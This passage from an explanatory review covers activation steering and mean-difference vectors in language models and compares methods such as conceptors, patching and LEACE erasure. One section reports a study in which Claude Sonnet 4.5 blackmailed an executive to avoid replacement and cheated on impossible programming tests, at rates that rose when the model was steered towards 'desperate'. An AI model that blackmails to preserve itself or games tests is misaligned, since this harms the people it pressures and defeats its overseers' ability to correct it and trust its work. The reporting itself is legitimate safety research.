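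Marks and Tegmark argued for the difference in means on these grounds, and tested it by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. They asked Llama-2 whether statements about the meanings of Spanish words were true, and added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements or subtracted it at the end of true ones. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did unsteered true ones, or labelled true statements false as confidently as it did unsteered false ones. The table averages the scores from adding and subtracting.

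| Statements used to find the direction | 13B: logistic regression | 13B: mean difference | 70B: logistic regression | 70B: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus negated versions | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The mean difference did better in seven of eight comparisons, although the probes classified these statements about equally well. Its advantage was large in the 13B model and small in the 70B model.

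Marks and Tegmark were surprised that adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements nearly halved the effect of the mean difference in the 13B model. In that model, true statements separate from false ones in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement, so the differences may have partly cancelled when averaged together. In the 70B model, where the directions agree, adding "smaller than" statements did not reduce the effect.

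A high score doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed the mean difference between nonfactual texts that ended in a likely word and those that ended in an unlikely word. This direction scored 0.62 in the 13B model, probably because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be the likely ones.

The choice between logistic regression and the mean difference matters more in some cases than in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions the two methods produce. Their average cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 in a fourth, where the groups overlapped more.

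The mean difference is also more repeatable than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from two halves of the data, split by topic. For English, using the last token in one model, the cosine between the two halves was 0.858 for the mean difference and 0.516 for the probe weights. For Yoruba, both cosines were close to zero (0.105 and −0.016), so averaging does not guarantee a stable direction.

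### When individual differences disagree

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigates why steering with a mean difference works for some behaviours and not others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) extends the analysis. Both use Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week.

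For each of 250 questions, researchers recorded the model's activation after the answer that showed a given behaviour and after the other answer, then subtracted the second from the first. They averaged these differences to get the steering vector. When they added this vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions, the model's preference for the intended answer rose on average but fell for about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

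Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two kinds of activation were well separated along the line between their averages. Braun measured separation by the discriminability index d′, the distance between the averages divided by the typical standard deviation. In the earlier example of two wide groups, d′ falls from 4 to 0.5 when the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 4.

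Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. This ratio was near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences are equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is 1 divided by the ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least, so even a successful steering vector can be a rough summary of the differences it averages.

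The lengths of the individual difference vectors had a single peak for every behaviour. Braun concluded that distributions with several peaks do not cause unreliable steering, but vectors can form separate clusters even when their lengths have a single peak. For example, vectors grouped around (3, 1) and (−3, 1) form two clusters with similar lengths.

Part of the link between agreement and steering may come from the length of the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter, and Braun added each vector without rescaling it. A shorter vector tends to have a smaller effect even if its direction is right. Steering also backfired on a smaller share of questions as agreement rose, and length should matter less for that result.

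Steering wasn't always more reliable when the individual differences agreed more closely. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question. In two formats with instructions and no answer filled in, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs gave almost the same vector as 500. But steering backfired on 29% to 43% of questions across the seven formats. The differences may have agreed partly because every question came with the same instructions.

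For one behaviour that was harder to steer, Braun also found that LDA separated the two kinds of activation completely and logistic regression left only a small overlap. This is weak evidence about the model, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to find the directions. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labelled, so only a test on new activations can show whether the separation is real.

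### Removing variation that other groups share

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) keep the mean but filter it using the spread of other groups. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, subtracts the average of all the group centroids from the target group's centroid. It then measures each group's scatter, the average squared distance from that common centre. If a group has a variance of 1 along some direction and its mean is 2 from the centre, its scatter along that direction is 1 + 2² = 5.

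The method scores each direction by

target group's scatter − r × average scatter of the other groups

The method finds the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score and projects the target's displacement onto them. If the target's scatter along a direction is 5 and the other groups' average scatter is 12, that direction scores −7 with r = 1, so the method will tend to discard it.

To test this, Xenos and colleagues chose ten concepts and drew about 90% of the examples for them from one topic. The displacement's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849 without the filter and 0.071 with it. A steering score that combines the concept's presence, fluency and instruction following fell by 46% for the unfiltered vector and 12% for the filtered one.

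The filter beat six other steering methods on each of four benchmarks with each of three models. On AxBench, which tests steering towards many different concepts, it improved on the plain mean difference by 75% to 151%.

Achieving these gains requires examples of other groups, enough sentences to estimate each group's scatter, and choices of k and r. Xenos and colleagues tuned both settings for each concept, but fixed values of 32 and 1 still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. On AxBench, prompting the model worked better than steering. The method also can't detect an unwanted property that only the target group has, because the property's scatter is high in that group and low elsewhere.

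### Splitting one average into several directions

When a group contains several clusters, researchers can replace the average with several vectors. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few of them.

They paired activations from biomedical answers with the most similar activations from general answers, then trained the autoencoder on the difference within each pair, with 16 directions and about four active at a time. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the directions that passed their filter corresponded to cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. The mean difference had mixed such topics together.

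To measure consistency, they steered the model on 128 unrelated instructions and used another model to name the concept that steering added to each answer. The score is the average cosine between the vectors for those names, so a direction that always adds the same concept scores high. The table compares the mean difference's score with the average scores for the autoencoder's directions and for directions from singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD is a standard way to find the directions that account for most of the vectors' squared length.

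| Model and depth | Mean difference | Autoencoder | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, halfway | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, halfway | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |

SVD scored higher in three of the four settings, so splitting the average matters more here than the choice of autoencoder. The comparison also gives both methods an advantage over the mean difference, because language models had already removed those of their directions with unclear or inconsistent effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen individual differences and found that it explained part of the improvement.

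A mean difference needs no training and always gives the same direction for the same examples. The autoencoder needs thousands of examples and many judgements by language models, and its directions depend on the random starting point and the number of directions allowed.

### Describing a group by its spread

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps more of a vector in directions where a set of activations varies more. In a principal direction with variance v, it keeps the fraction v / (v + λ) of the vector's component, where the researcher chooses λ. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of the component in a direction with variance 9 and 50% in one with variance 1.

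Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* that a conceptor fitted to two opposing groups together, such as positive and negative reviews, is the sum of three parts. These are the average of the two groups' own conceptors, a part due to the distance between the groups' means, and a part due to differences in how the groups spread.

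The third part can exist even when the means are equal. In the earlier example, one group had the values −1 and 1 and the other had −3 and 3, so their variances are 1 and 9. With λ = 1, the groups' own conceptors keep 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.70 on average. The pooled variance is 5, so the joint conceptor keeps 5/6, or 0.83. The extra 0.13 comes entirely from the difference in spread, which a difference in means does not measure.

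Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested five models on sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. For political stance, the line between the means retained about 24% of a new sentence's squared length, compared with 36% for a conceptor with one direction and 52% for a conceptor with 20. Some of the squared length that the centroids left unexplained in DeepSeek-V3 might also be variation that a conceptor would retain. But a conceptor mainly retains the directions in which activations vary most, and these can reflect topic and wording.

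Conceptors steered the models' answers more effectively than adding the mean difference did, but this advantage did not depend on describing the group with many directions. A judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones and picked those that expressed the target more strongly. The full conceptor won 47.1% of the time, a one-direction version 50.1%, adding the mean difference 13.4%, and prompting 74.4%.

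The part of the conceptor due to the means predicted which of the two groups a sentence belonged to better than 20 directions did in 25 of 30 comparisons. A full conceptor is also much larger than a centroid, with nearly 17 million entries in a model that has 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

### Checks before trusting a centroid

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested which simple measurements predict whether a mean difference will steer well, using six models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

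squared length of the mean difference / sum of the two groups' total variances

This measure correlated with steering success at 0.76, and the average cosine between individual differences and their mean correlated almost as strongly. In simulated data with a known true direction, both measures closely tracked how well the mean difference recovered that direction. These results are correlations, and all the steering tests used multiple-choice questions.

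Both measures need a baseline, because small groups score well by chance. If two groups of n independent sentences have the same true mean, the expected signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/n, or 0.2 for five sentences. Braun's length ratio is about √n for unrelated vectors, so five of them give about 2.2, close to the value for the most steerable behaviours. The average cosine between pairs of differences avoids this problem, because it is about 0 for unrelated vectors whatever the group size. If this cosine is used on a single group's sentence vectors, they will all appear to agree unless researchers first subtract the global mean.

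| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average cosine between pairs of differences | Close to 0 |
| d′ along the mean difference, on new sentences | Below about 1, meaning heavy overlap |
| Cosine between centroids from two halves of the group, after centring | Far below 1 |
| Group split into two clusters, then new sentences projected onto the line between the clusters' means | Two separate humps |
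| Quadratic probe compared with a linear one, on new sentences | Quadratic probe much more accurate |

Low agreement can come from two clusters or from one wide cloud. Projecting new sentences onto the line between the clusters helps distinguish these cases. The sentences must be new because a clustering algorithm will divide even a single round cloud in two. The average template in the DeepSeek-V3 study has about 22 sentences, enough to compute pairwise cosines but probably too few to detect clusters or a ring.

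## Does the model use what the centroid captures?

Researchers measure similarity on saved copies of a model's activations. Removing a centroid from those copies can't affect the model, which has already finished processing the sentence. If similarity falls, the centroid contributed to the similarity score, but the model may not need it to produce its output.

Suppose hidden states had just two numbers and the next layer used only the first. The vectors (1, 9) and (−1, 9) have a cosine of 0.98. Deleting the second number from both lowers the cosine to −1 but doesn't change the output. Deleting the first raises the cosine to 1 and removes everything the next layer uses. The cosine therefore doesn't measure what the next layer uses. Probes have the same limitation, because a vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

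To test whether a model uses what an average captures, researchers change its hidden states while it runs and observe how its output changes. They have replaced a hidden state with an average (patching), erased the differences between groups' averages, and added a difference in means (steering). None of these experiments involved the DeepSeek-V3 centroids. Acevedo and colleagues analysed only saved activations, and no published study appears to have put their edited vectors back into the model to see what text it generates.

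### Translating an average

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B can translate a word when given the average of its hidden states in several languages. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a new word to translate.

The first experiment copied the hidden state of one prompt's last token into another prompt, one layer at a time. For example, the source prompt might ask for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and the target prompt for "lemon" to be translated from French to Chinese. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the model's most likely answer depended on which layer was copied.

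| Layer replaced | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The model therefore seems to determine the output language first and the concept a few layers later. This order fits two hypotheses. The model might represent a concept separately from its language, then express it in whichever language the prompt requires. Or it might always entangle the two, and so need a different translation process for each language pair.

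Dumas and colleagues reasoned that averaging hidden states over languages would distinguish these hypotheses. If each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average keeps the concept part intact. If the two are entangled, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use.

The researchers averaged the hidden states of one concept over five prompts, whose input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then replaced the French word's hidden state in a French-to-Chinese prompt with this average, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model usually gave the averaged concept in Chinese, and with a higher probability than when the researchers used a hidden state from German alone.

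As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words. This gave no improvement, so the gain came from mixing languages and not from smoothing out differences between prompts. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote. The German word "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but the Spanish "castillo" means only a castle, so an average over both would favour the meaning "castle".

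The gain could also come from the average including the hidden state of the correct answer, since Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language. Leaving the output language out of the average would rule this out.

A second test partly does so. The researchers put the averages into a prompt that asked for a definition, then scored each definition by its similarity to reference definitions. Definitions written from the averages scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word normally, and slightly better than those written from hidden states from one language. For definitions in English and French, the averages were built without any words from the language of the answer. Writing a definition also takes many tokens, so the model can use the average for more than naming a single word.

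Even so, an entangled representation could still work after averaging. Suppose "book" were (1, 0) in German and (0, 1) in Spanish, so the two vectors had nothing in common. A later layer that adds the two numbers would get 1 from either language, and also from their average, (0.5, 0.5). Any linear operation that gives the same correct result for each language also gives it for the average. Llama's later layers are not linear, so the experiment could have failed, but its success rules out only the kinds of entanglement that averaging would disrupt.

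Averaging over languages also improved translation in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The concepts came from a list of 200 simple words that can be drawn as pictures. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also averaged single words, so their result doesn't show that a model can use the average of whole sentences. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same kind of patching to study how shared concepts emerge during training.

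### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Patching shows that a model can use an average when it receives one, while erasure tests whether the model normally needs the information. *LEACE* describes two erasure tests, both of which make the average hidden state the same for every part of speech.

The first test edited BERT one layer at a time and measured how well it could fill in missing words. Erasing part of speech had a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, even though probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. One possible reason is that after an early erasure, the remaining layers can recover the part of speech from the surrounding words, while a late erasure leaves few layers to do so.

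The second test, called concept scrubbing, prevents this by erasing part of speech at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later ones, so the researchers started at the first layer and fitted each erasure on hidden states computed with the earlier erasures already applied. They used about four million tokens for fitting and another four million to measure how well each model predicted the next token.

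The table gives the results in bits per byte, where lower is better. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. SAL is an earlier erasure method that also makes the averages equal but changes the vectors more.

| Model | No change | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
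| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did little harm, but LEACE made every model's score at least 2.5 times as high. This is good evidence that the models rely on directions that distinguish parts of speech.

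The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because some of it must come from damage to other information. LEACE and SAL both prevent a linear classifier from detecting part of speech, yet SAL did much more harm. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted worse than a method that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a model worse than a method that ignores context, so the edits probably also left these models with hidden states that their later layers couldn't process properly.

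The random control is also weak. Each hidden state in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 numbers, so erasing 17 random directions removes only about 0.4% of its squared length on average. Erasing the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably removes more. A fairer comparison would be to erase an unrelated property whose averages differ by as much.

These were averages over individual tokens, but the syntax centroids for DeepSeek-V3 probably contain much of the same information, because sentences with the same POS template have the same part of speech in each position. So models plausibly use some of what a syntax centroid contains, but no one has tested whether they use the template as a whole.

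### Steering 17 models with sentence averages

Steering tests whether adding an average to a model's hidden states shifts the output in the expected direction. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* on 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 24 concepts, such as Paris, they averaged hidden states over about three to eight sentences and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. They added the result to the model's hidden states on neutral prompts like "My favourite … is" and measured how much the model favoured words like "Paris" and "Eiffel" over words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo.

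The researchers began the audit by adding each mean difference at the same layer and with the same multiplier in every model, then measuring the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

However, the same multiplier gave each model a different dose. The mean difference was between 12% and 27% as long as the hidden state, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore applied four controls:

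- They chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and measured the effect on the others.
- They gave every direction the same length and set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length.
- The Paris direction had to favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither.
- They compared scores with those from shuffled labels or fake concepts, and reported confidence intervals.

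The table gives results for the Qwen3 models with these controls. A concept passes if it meets the third condition. The two pass rates come from separate analyses, so only their overall patterns are comparable. The effect is the average change in the log-probability difference between the target and control words.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | Pass rate, chosen on other concepts | Effect, chosen on other concepts |
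|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

With a fixed layer and strength, steering seemed to get less reliable in larger models, the opposite of the first result. This pattern also disappeared when the layer and strength were chosen using other concepts. Steering worked best about 80% of the way through the network in every model, while the fixed layer was two thirds of the way through.

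The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no detectable trend but that a moderate rise remains possible. Their interval is probably too narrow, because they calculated it by resampling concepts and the effect also varies a lot between models. An ordinary regression on the five effects in the table gives an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3, which is consistent with a steep trend in either direction.

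The original rise was no longer significant when the researchers corrected any one of three choices: unscaled directions, the first-token score, or the fixed layer and strength. When they changed only the score, the trend narrowly missed significance, with a slope of 0.22 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.62.

The evidence that steering works at all is much stronger. The effect was significantly above zero in all 17 models, ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini. In Qwen3-8B, it was larger for objects (20.4) and people (17.4) than for abstract ideas such as freedom (7.5).

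However, some of the averaged sentences contained the concept's name, and the test measured the probability of that name and related words. Adding the average may therefore have only made particular words more likely. Wu and colleagues suggest building directions from sentences that never mention the name and measuring effects that don't depend on specific words.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic measured effects of that kind in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They built averages for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

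The researchers averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the mean over all the emotions, which removes what the stories have in common, such as being fiction. Finally, they found the directions that account for half of the variation in hidden states on emotionally neutral texts, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. The main findings also held without this last step.

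The researchers then steered the model with the vectors. In one test, they had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

In another test, the model played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail when the added vector was 5% as long as a typical hidden state.

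| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In an example where the model cheated after being steered towards "desperate", its text showed no obvious sign of desperation. The vector therefore did more than promote related words, which may be all the Paris vectors do.

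These effects show that the directions influence behaviour, but the directions may contain more than emotion. Stories about desperate characters probably also share deadlines, high stakes and a lack of good options. Subtracting the mean over all emotions would leave those features in the "desperate" vector, and any of them might encourage cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain. Comparing desperate characters with calm ones in the same emergencies would help separate the emotion from the situation.

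### Are the edited vectors realistic?

An edit can also change the output by creating a hidden state that the model would never produce on its own. Later layers might then respond in ways that reveal little about how the model normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a mean difference, produce such states.

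They illustrate the danger with a tiny three-unit network. Each unit outputs 0 unless its input is high enough, and the network assigns a vector to group A if the three outputs add up to more than 0. The table shows the outputs for two vectors from each group, before and after adding the mean difference to the vectors from group B.

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
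| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits have the intended effect. The first works only through unit 3, which no natural vector activates, while the second works through unit 1, which group A also activates. A researcher who looked only at the network's outputs would count both as evidence about how it recognises group A.

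An unnatural hidden state can also be harmless, for instance if it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim a researcher is making. If researchers only want to control a model's behaviour, it may not matter which units produce the effect.

One precaution is to make small edits. If the added vector is perpendicular to the hidden state and 5% as long, as in the blackmail test, the edited state has a cosine of 0.999 with the original. At 50%, the strength used in the test of preferences, the cosine would be 0.89. At 100%, one of the strengths used in the 17-model audit, it would be 0.71.

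A high cosine between edited and original activations doesn't always show that an edit stayed in the normal range, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 in Google's Gemma 3 and takes this as evidence that its edits did. But in 95% of cases, two natural activations from different trials had a cosine of at least 0.997, so an edit with a cosine of 0.99 would change an activation more than switching to another trial usually does. The paper's other argument is stronger. Edits caused similar shifts at several token positions, but only one of those positions affected the model's answers.

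In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations reveals misleading successes. They added units to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The units stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on after an edit, so the researchers knew which edits succeeded because of them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", these misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did, so distance alone is a poor test for them.

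They instead repeat the edited run while keeping each later neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer largely disappears, the edit probably worked through abnormal activity. In the original models, without the extra units, the preference largely disappeared for at most 0.2% of successful edits made with a mean difference, even though they had multiplied some of the differences by up to five.

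This result is encouraging for steering with averages, but the test missed nearly all misleading successes in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which the added units pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. The test also covered only simple two-way choices and ignored any effect that passed through attention.

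Averages may be safer than directions trained to change the output, because training rewards any direction that gives the right answer, even one that works through an abnormal route. A difference in means is computed only from natural activations, without searching for an effect on the output. When Liu and Chen trained directions on models with the extra units, 81% to 100% of the successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those units, unless the units kept every neuron within its normal range.

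### Putting the DeepSeek-V3 centroids back

Researchers can't test the DeepSeek-V3 centroids in this way using averages over tokens, because the model has no single sentence vector that an edited average could replace. They could use the concatenated version, since a syntax centroid for six tokens divides into six vectors, one for each position.

Sentences cut off partway, such as "We must carefully observe the", would make a good test because the grammar strongly favours a noun or an adjective next. Researchers could compute centroids from other sentences cut off at the same point. They could then subtract the matching centroid and add back the global mean at each position, to keep the hidden states near their normal range. They would need to do this at every layer, since later layers might otherwise recover the structure from the words.

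If the model uses the template, removing the template's centroid should make it worse at predicting the next word's part of speech, and should do more harm than removing the centroid of another template of equal length. If both removals did equal harm, removing the matching centroid would have lowered similarity without taking away anything specific that the model needs for this prediction.
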